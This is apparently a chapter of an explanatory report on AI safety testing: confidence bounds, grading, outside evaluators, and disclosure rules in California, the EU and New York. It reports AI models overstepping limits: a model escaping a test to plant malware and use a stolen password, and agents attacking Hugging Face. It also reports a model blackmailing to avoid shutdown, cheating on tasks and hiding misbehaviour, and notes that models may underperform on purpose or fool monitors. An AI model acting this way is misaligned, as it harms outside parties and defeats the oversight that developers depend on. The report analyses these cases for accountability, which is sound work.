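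The most serious case involved a later model, Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. It tried to get money for a phone number, found a free email service instead, and uploaded malicious software to a public site where programmers download code. Fifteen systems installed the software. Mythos 5 then used a password from one of them to get into a security company's database.

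Anthropic's first account of the incidents was a sincere reassurance, but it turned out to be too generous. Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later reran Mythos 5 from various points in the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the model's behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning, and regrets making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

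Some findings support the February argument. None of the models tried to hide what they had done, worked with other models, or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic had removed the cyber safeguards that come with its products, as is usual in such tests. It found that one set of those safeguards would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. The company thinks similar behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

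The findings on testing and monitoring are less comforting. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It also tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after the event. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. An argument that relies on monitors to catch bad behavior is weaker if a model can mislead them without trying to hide.

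Readers could not have judged how serious this was from numbers alone. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 69 million. Six of the seven were among the roughly 141,000 transcripts in its original search, which covered security tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. That is a rate of one in 23,500. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. All of these figures can be accurate, but the one-in-69-million rate is so low mostly because the search included transcripts in which the model had no opportunity or reason to break into anything, and the 80% rate comes from an exercise that Anthropic designed to provoke the behavior.

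How much the incidents should change a reader's estimate of catastrophic risk depends on how much more likely they were if the risk is high than if it is low. Suppose a reader thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, an average of about 0.5%. If a break-in of this kind has a 20% chance of happening in the safer case and a 60% chance in the more dangerous one, seeing it makes the dangerous case three times as likely as the safer one and raises the average to about 0.75%. If break-ins were equally likely in both cases, the estimate should not change.

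Those percentages are invented, and outsiders don't know what figures Anthropic would give instead. By August it had raised its rating for this kind of danger from "very low" to "low", but readers can't tell from either word how many break-ins the company had expected. Anthropic could have published a forecast of break-ins in February, as it did for public jailbreaks, for readers to compare with what happened in July.

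## What can a numeric safety bound establish?

Suppose Heron's developer adds filters to the model, runs 300 new trials and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, since a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts would pass this test 97% of the time. The developer can account for this by reporting an *upper confidence bound*, the highest failure rate compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence.

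### No failures in 300 trials

Let p be the chance that Heron fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through all 300 without a failure is (1 − p)^300. This chance shrinks as p rises, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The developer can say with 95% confidence that Heron fails in less than about 1% of attempts. After n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 such trials and a bound of one in a million requires three million. In the original test, Heron failed 3 times in 400, a rate of 0.75%, which gives an upper bound of about 1.9%.

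A failure rate of 1% is high for a product that many people use. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.99996

and the average number of failures is ten. The same 300 trials are also compatible with a model that never fails, so "below 1%" is still a vague message, like the other numeric bounds discussed earlier.

The 95% means that a model with a 1% failure rate would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. It is not the chance that the true rate is below 1%. Suppose that of 100 similar models, 10 never fail and 90 fail in 1% of attempts. All 10 perfect models pass the test, along with four or five of the others, so about three in ten of the models that pass have a 1% failure rate. Readers also need to know how many tests the developer ran, because a model that fails 1% of the time will pass about one in every 20 tests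 of this size.

Some dangerous behavior is too rare for 300 trials to reveal. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, for example, involved six of the test runs it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A test of 300 runs would miss behavior that rare about 99% of the time, and a developer would need around 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

### Independent and representative trials

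If testers run each of 30 prompts 10 times, and Heron always responds to the same prompt in the same way, the testers have effectively run 30 trials rather than 300. The upper bound is then 9.5% instead of 1%. Failures can cluster too. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that four of its six runs affected the same organization. If those four had a common cause, they are weaker evidence about the general rate than four unrelated break-ins would be.

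A bound applies only to the kind of request that testers sampled. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a determined attacker, and Heron fails on every such request and on no others. Testers who draw 300 requests at random from ordinary use have a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If they see none, their bound of 1% is correct for requests overall, although the failure rate among attackers is 100%.

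The bound also depends on how accurately the answers are graded. If a grader misses half of the harmful ones, 300 answers without a flag are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. Many developers now use AI models as graders. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic cautions that such a grader may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if it also contains harmful information.

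### From the test to the world

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026), a biologist recommends reading safety tests like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support. Even a well-run test with 300 independent trials may support only a narrow claim.

More trials tighten the bound, but they don't make up for weak elicitation. Testers who type only simple requests could get 3,000 clean results and a bound of 0.1%, even though Heron's chemists got usable help in 21 of 50 attempts after engineers removed the model's refusals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding that a single technique, such as giving a model tools or prompting it to reason in steps, can raise its score enough to rival much larger models. It also notes that removing safeguards doesn't guarantee the highest score.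 OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also made it less capable.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August risk report that models may do this more often than it believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, on human instructions or by its own choice, for instance to face less monitoring later. A dangerous model that recognized every test and behaved safely during it would pass 300 trials or 3 million without a failure, so running more trials would not distinguish it from a harmless model.

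For this reason, fewer failures are not always good news. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior. METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious this behavior was, because that suggested OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If future models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

Most tests of dangerous abilities measure a stand-in for the harm, such as answers to biology questions instead of laboratory work. The research organization Epoch AI concluded that existing biology tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, mostly because they provide limited information. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating stricter safeguards, because the test results made the danger plausible.

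Stand-ins can also exaggerate danger. In one Anthropic experiment, models threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had set out to provoke blackmail and had tried repeatedly. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticized many such tests for lacking hypotheses and control conditions. The rate of blackmail in such a test is not an estimate of the rate in actual use.

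Real users can also keep trying. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, found that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with a single message and 24.68% of the time over a longer conversation. Ten independent single-message attempts would succeed at least once about as often as the longer conversation, though messages in a conversation aren't independent because an attacker can build on each answer. A developer therefore has to state what it counts as one trial. If each message fails independently, the same model can be described as failing in 1% of messages or in 4.9% of five-message conversations.

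### From a score to the chance of a catastrophe

Even a perfect estimate of how often Heron helps an attacker would not give the probability of a mass poisoning, which also depends on how many people try and how much harm follows.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose combining such factors in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. Analysts can estimate the probabilities from test results, attack data and expert judgment, and update them as evidence arrives. For phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), Jackson and colleagues consider how convincingly AI writes, how well it tailors messages to a victim, how much of the attack it automates and how well defenses work.

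A hypothetical example shows how uncertainty accumulates. Suppose everyone accepts a test result showing that 80% of the phishing messages a model writes are convincing. Experts think a clumsy message fools 2% of the people who see it, but they disagree about whether a convincing one fools 5% or 20%. The average message would then fool between 4.4% and 16.4% of readers. Experts also disagree about whether email filters stop 50% or 95% of the messages. The share of messages that succeed is therefore between 0.22% and 8.2%, and the highest estimate is about 37 times the lowest.

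*Expert elicitation*, the systematic collection of specialists' estimates, can link a test result directly to the chance of a catastrophe. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. The fivefold increase came from the experts' judgment, since nobody has data on epidemics caused with the help of such a model.

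A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

### One model, three time horizons

How testers score a result can matter more than how many trials they run. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes people. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source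 code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails five and cheats on three. Its success rate is 20% if testers count cheating as failure, 29% if they exclude the attempts where it cheated and 50% if they count cheating as success.

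None of these rules is right for every purpose. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. An official who worries about AI breaking into computer systems may care that the model can find and exploit flaws in its surroundings. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating avoids the choice, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

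The interval around 11.3 hours reflects only chance variation under one scoring rule, so it includes neither 71 nor 270. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. A developer could have published "11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40" without writing anything false, but readers would have thought the measurement far more certain than METR did.

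A test's format can matter in the same way. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined a virology test on which OpenAI had reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question. When SecureBio, which designed the test, asked them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden o3's improvement. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI wasn't necessarily trying to make o3 look safer, but readers couldn't see the difference.

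### False precision

A number has *false precision* if it is more exact than the evidence supports. In the phishing example, an analyst might assume that a convincing message fools 10% of readers and that filters stop 75% of messages, and then report that 2.1% succeed. The calculation is correct, but readers can't tell from the figure 2.1% that reasonable assumptions lead to anything from 0.22% to 8.2%.

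Reporting an interval works well when chance is the main source of error. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reported a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. When the result depends on a choice, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the developer should publish the result under each reasonable option.

Developers can also state their assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should be required to identify and defend, in any safety plan, the key assumptions behind their tests. These include assumptions about future models, whose abilities developers can only infer from existing ones. A reader who knows that the 2.1% figure assumes filters stop 75% of messages can redo the calculation with 50% and get 4.2%.

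Fixing the threshold before running the test also helps. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells an outside organization in advance that a score below 60% will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory skills, because people with only a science degree score 60%. A higher score would lead to further testing. The developer can still change its interpretation later, but it has to disclose the change.

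Without a numeric threshold, a company can report steadily rising scores and conclude every time that they are not high enough. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce some biology work without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biological threshold. Zvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but asked what higher number would have changed the decision.

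Another laboratory also needs the full test configuration, including active safeguards, tools and time limits, to repeat the test.

### What the reporting standards recommend

STREAM turns these remedies into a checklist of 28 criteria. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard in consultation with 23 outside experts, and it covers question-based tests of chemical and biological abilities.

| Topic | Criteria | Examples of what to report |
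|---|---|---|
| Threat | 3 | The kind of attacker, scores that would rule the danger in or out, a sample question |
| Construction and marking | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, graders' qualifications and how often they agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompting methods and tools |
| Results | 3 | Average or best score, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions |
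| Comparison | 5 | How human experts scored and how much time they had, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have refuted it, forecasts, time to consider the results, disagreements |

STREAM gives a report one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for meeting the minimum. If a detail would help an attacker, the developer can give it to an independent organization and publish that organization's statement about it. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM rates only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a clear description of a bad test. The first version also doesn't cover trials that measure how much a model helps people, or experts' attempts to break its safeguards, so it wouldn't cover the work of Heron's two chemists.

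Reed and colleagues, all three of whom helped write STREAM, applied it to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria they compared, no report met seven, and each of the other 16 was partly met by at least one report. No developer published a sample question, fully described its elicitation or specified what results would have refuted its conclusion. Other gaps differed between reports. On the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

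When Reed and colleagues added the missing scores from human experts to Google DeepMind's six test results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and possibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is only approximate because the experts took a harder version of that test.

Unlike STREAM, which is about what a model can do, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) is about whether a model "did the right thing" when someone made a request. Anthropic writes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic's three priorities are to define the measure before testing, check AI graders against human experts and report statistical uncertainty.

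Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations, with a second AI model playing the user, and failing the tested model if any of its answers is inappropriate. In one example, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative, and no single question looks harmful. Anthropic wants developers to count refusals of harmless requests too, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on many safety tests. In other guidance, it advises developers to test the product they make claims about, because a model may behave differently in a consumer chatbot than when programmers connect to it directly.

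This advice would improve many published numbers, but a company that defines its measure in advance can still wait for the results before deciding what score is good enough. STREAM goes further and calls for developers to report which results would have changed their conclusion.

Government guidance overlaps with both. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), calls for evaluators to share the purpose, method, configuration, uncertainty and limits of each test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) refers readers elsewhere for more detail on testing AI agents, which also raises questions such as how to isolate the test environment. Anthropic's break-ins happened during tests of AI agents.

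### Rewriting "very unlikely"

Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a guide for companies that build products with its models, gives "safe outputs" as an example of a bad criterion. Its better version is that a content filter flags less than 0.1% of outputs in 10,000 trials. A company could check this, but passing would not show that the true rate is below 0.1%. Nine flagged outputs would pass, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate would be about 0.16%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the filter could flag at most four. The filter may also miss some harmful outputs.

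Heron's developer might begin with the sentence "With our new filters, Heron is very unlikely to help anyone make a toxic gas." A precise version would be longer:

> We tested Heron 2.1 with the same filters our customers get. Four chemists wrote 5,000 opening requests for help with making a toxic gas, and we drew 300 at random. A chemist continued each conversation for up to ten messages. Two other chemists, working separately, found no usable help in any of the conversations. On February 20, before the test, we told an outside laboratory that we would delay the release if Heron failed once. With 95% confidence, Heron fails in less than 1% of conversations like these. Without the filters and trained refusals, two chemists got usable help in 21 of 50 attempts. We have not estimated the probability of an attack.

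With access to the logs and the model, a reader could check several things:

- The arithmetic gives 1% for 300 conversations without a failure.
- The logs contain 300 conversations with Heron 2.1, and the developer drew the opening requests at random.
- Other chemists who mark a sample of the answers also find no usable help.
- The outside laboratory confirms the date and the limit.
- A second team that repeats the test gets a similar result. Ten failures in 300 would be strong evidence against the claim, since a model with a 1% failure rate would do that badly only about once in 1,000 tests.

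The reader still couldn't tell whether Heron had recognized the test, or whether real attackers would be more inventive than the four chemists. But a reader who expects someone to get around the filters and refusals could use the 21 in 50 as a starting point instead of the 1%.

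## Who checks the claims, and what does the law require?

Heron's developer could have reported "no usable help in 300" conversations without running any of them. That figure is as easy to write as "very low", and if no outsider can see the logs, a developer whose model failed 40 times can write it too. The figure is then cheap talk, and readers who realize this will ignore it.

### Checks, fines and reputation

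An auditor can solve this problem by recounting the failures in the logs, and doesn't need to check every claim. Suppose a false claim would bring the developer $50 million in extra sales, and getting caught would cost it $400 million in canceled contracts. Lying then pays only if the chance of getting caught is below one in eight (50/400).

Fines work the same way, but they have to be large. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, caps them at $1 million per violation. If a fine were the only consequence, a lie that earned a developer $50 million would be profitable even if the state always caught it.

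Fining developers for false statements without requiring exact ones may also make reports vaguer. A prosecutor with the logs can prove that "no failures in 300" is false, but would struggle to disprove a claim that the failure rate is "very low".

A developer may also stay honest to protect its reputation, provided that people eventually learn the truth. They might learn the truth about a test from an employee, a lawsuit or a later report, but a catastrophe forecast is much harder to check. Reputation therefore gives a developer more reason to be honest about its tests than about its forecasts.

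### Can easier checking backfire?

Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, show that a developer may disclose less when readers can check its claims more cheaply. In their model, the sender commits to a public test before anyone knows the result, and a more revealing test costs the sender more. Receivers see the result and can pay to learn the whole truth before they accept or reject the product. The sender wants as many acceptances as possible.

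Suppose there are 100 AI models, 20 safe and 80 dangerous, each with its own receiver. A receiver accepts a model that is at least as likely to be safe as dangerous, and loses 1 point for accepting a dangerous model or rejecting a safe one. Receivers who check give up between 0 and 1 point, with the amounts spread evenly across receivers. If revealing information is fairly burdensome for the sender (2.5 in the theoretical model's units), the sender's best test exposes 60 of the dangerous models and leaves the other 40 models, 20 safe and 20 dangerous, in one group.

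Now halve the cost of checking. The sender's best choice is to publish nothing.

| Per 100 models | Checking costs 0 to 1 | Checking costs 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that the sender exposes | 60 | 0 |
| Models that receivers check | 20 | 40 |
| Dangerous models accepted | 10 | 0 |
| Safe models rejected | 0 | 12 |
| Receivers' total loss from mistakes and checking | 15 | 16 |

The public test costs the sender the value of 15 acceptances. At first it brings in 30 acceptances, because half the receivers in the group of 40 accept without checking. When checking is cheap, all 40 check and only the 20 with safe models accept, which would leave the sender with the value of 5 acceptances after paying for the test. Without a test, the sender gets 8 acceptances from receivers who check for themselves and find that their model is safe.

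Receivers check twice as many models but make more mistakes, and the sender is worse off too. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that this can happen for any starting share of safe products below one half. But they treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Someone who mainly wants to keep dangerous models off the market would prefer the second column, where receivers reject 12 safe models but accept no dangerous ones.

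However, if disclosure places little burden on the sender and all receivers apply the same standard, easier checking never makes the sender disclose less and sometimes makes it disclose more. An AI developer that has already run its tests may be closer to this case, because it can publish the counts with little added burden, though fully describing its safeguards would be more burdensome.

The effect of checking also depends on whether the findings spread. Lukyanov and Safaryan consider a version in which each check's finding has a fixed chance of reaching the whole audience. As the audience grows, the sender eventually publishes nothing, yet receivers come close to knowing everything, because somebody checks and the finding spreads. For AI, this result depends on whether the few people who can check are free to publish.

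### What outside evaluators may see and publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or provide more evidence for them. Until recently, these assessments were mostly short visits or reviews of finished documents. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them. Its staff also spent three weeks each at Anthropic and OpenAI trying to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents, and found new weaknesses at both.

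METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 14 report came out 67 and 83 days later, so early readers had to judge the report without them. A review may also not examine the developer's choice of what to publish. The February section on automated research relied heavily on unpublished evidence, but METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These *embedded evaluators* would have roughly the same access as an employee.

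Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to that. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, but it cannot veto these employees' findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

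Most other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.

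OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They may see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. It can use selected models, training data and monitoring records, and will publish two reports.
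- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire analyzes what happens inside models during training. It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

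Under Apollo's terms, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

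This at least makes a refusal visible. If Apollo reports that OpenAI declined to confirm an employee's account, readers know that something is missing and can ask why. They may still be too optimistic about what is missing, as receivers in the Maryland experiment were.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) mainly objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff the assessors can interview. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That may be the largest gap, because a safety framework can reassure readers only if the developer follows it.

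Employees could fill some of the gap if they felt free to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who have watched the dispute may hesitate to tell an assessor about a missing test.

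Companies have some reason to limit access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Access alone also doesn't guarantee a thorough check. The outside researchers who investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face spent six days on site and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

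### Who pays the auditor?

In September, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that encourages each of them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and CNBC notes that it remains unclear who will pay these reviewers, what they will see and to whom they will report. OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. A company could apparently meet those commitments with a much narrower check, and the public might see little of the result.

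Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, so Accenture could lose more than the evaluation contract if it upset Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. METR relies on other funding and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months.

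Government money would remove that conflict but could create another problem. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which auditors choose whether to invest in good methods, and AI companies see that choice before deciding how safely to behave. Paying auditors mainly for the violations they catch can destroy the market for good audits, even though it seems efficient.

Suppose a good audit costs 1 more than a useless one, and the government pays auditors 3 for every violation they catch. Companies behave safely when they face a good auditor, so the good auditor catches nothing and ends up 1 worse off than a useless one. Auditors then stop investing in good audits, and companies stop being careful because they no longer face good auditors.

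Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors for every audit unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have caught. If the payment is 3 and half of all missed violations come to light, a useless auditor facing careless companies gets 1.5 on average, while a good auditor gets 3 − 1 = 2. This depends on the government discovering what auditors missed, which is realistic for a miscounted test, but evidence of a danger that has not yet caused harm may come too late.

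### What three sets of rules require

California, the European Union and New York have each written disclosure rules for developers of the most capable models. None of these rules requires a developer to publish a numeric bound on the risk.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Public safety framework and a report with each new model | Framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office | Public safety framework and incident reports to the state |
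| Thresholds | The developer describes how it sets its own | Measurable tiers with a safety margin | The developer describes its own |
| False or misleading statements | Bans them if they are material | Fines under the AI Act for misleading answers to the Commission | The attorney general can sue over false statements |
| Outside checks | The developer describes how it uses them | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | No compulsory audit |
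| Numbers or description | Description | Measurable thresholds, but risk estimates may be in words | Description |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses the thresholds for catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

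Under SB 53, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The law covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm without specifying a probability. A risk tolerance needs both a severity and a probability, so two developers could comply with the law while accepting chances of catastrophe that differ a hundredfold.

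SB 53 also bans materially false *or misleading* statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This could cover the report on Heron that left out the two chemists, even though every sentence in it was true, but the state would first have to learn about the chemists. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and the state may be most likely to learn of the omission from one of them.

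A large developer also breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to write "we will test regularly" rather than "we will test every three months", which is easier to enforce. Anthropic was once three days late on a commitment with a specific deadline like this.

The EU code is stricter about thresholds. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties for models with "systemic risk". Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in numbers, words or both. A signatory could therefore meet these requirements with a test score for the threshold and "low" for the risk.

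The code's model reports go to officials. They include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see what the model did as well as its score. Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce risk, so the code may leave expert readers much better informed than the public.

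Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, which might outweigh what it gains by lying. But the Act's specific penalty for misleading information applies to a developer's answers to Commission requests, not to its blog posts.

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its final form largely follows California's approach. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report on them annually. That office could make developers' descriptions easier to compare, even if it doesn't make them numeric.

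Older laws can apply to misleading statements too. On November 16, the attorney general of California sued OpenAI under the state's general rules on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of assuring the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments with robust monitoring, even though its agents had escaped before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

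If the state wins, developers will know that they can be punished for misleading claims such as "robust monitoring", even if the claims contain no numbers. But a prosecutor still needs facts to check such claims against. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and heavily edited messages. If that is true, even an attorney general has trouble checking a developer's claims after a known attack.

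### Safety as information for investors

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) would use securities law instead. Publicly traded US companies already have to disclose what is *material*, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Since 2023 they have had to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. Strauss and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI incidents, and a new section in annual reports on who oversees the company's AI, how the company tests it and what happens when it fails.

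One study examined 7,856 event reports that mentioned AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model classified 4,952 as positive and 1,367 as negative. Companies rarely mentioned safety. We would expect this pattern if companies choose which events are important enough to announce, but it doesn't prove that they hid bad news, since some may have had none.

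Under the proposal, companies would mostly disclose descriptions. A company would track figures such as how often its model gives harmful answers or is jailbroken, and its lawyers would consider a filing if a figure changed unusually, but the company would not have to publish the figures. Standard electronic labels would at least let readers find the same topic in every company's report.

A larger problem is that investors' losses are limited. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its models have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe that costs the world $50 trillion. The average cost to the world is $5 billion a year. Shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, so their average loss is at most $100 million a year, or 0.01% of that value, which an investor might reasonably ignore.

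Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argue in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that companies should disclose the risks of commercial competition in their filings, but not the risk of a runaway superintelligence. That distinction has since become harder to draw. The attack on Hugging Face was a loss of control, and the state now wants OpenAI to give up profits because of it, which would matter to any investor.

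When Strauss and colleagues wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private and so exempt from these filings. They wanted Congress to reverse a 2012 law that had raised the number of shareholders a company could have before it had to report publicly. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so the existing rules now apply to it, but the new items for AI are still only a proposal.

### Would compulsory disclosure discourage testing?

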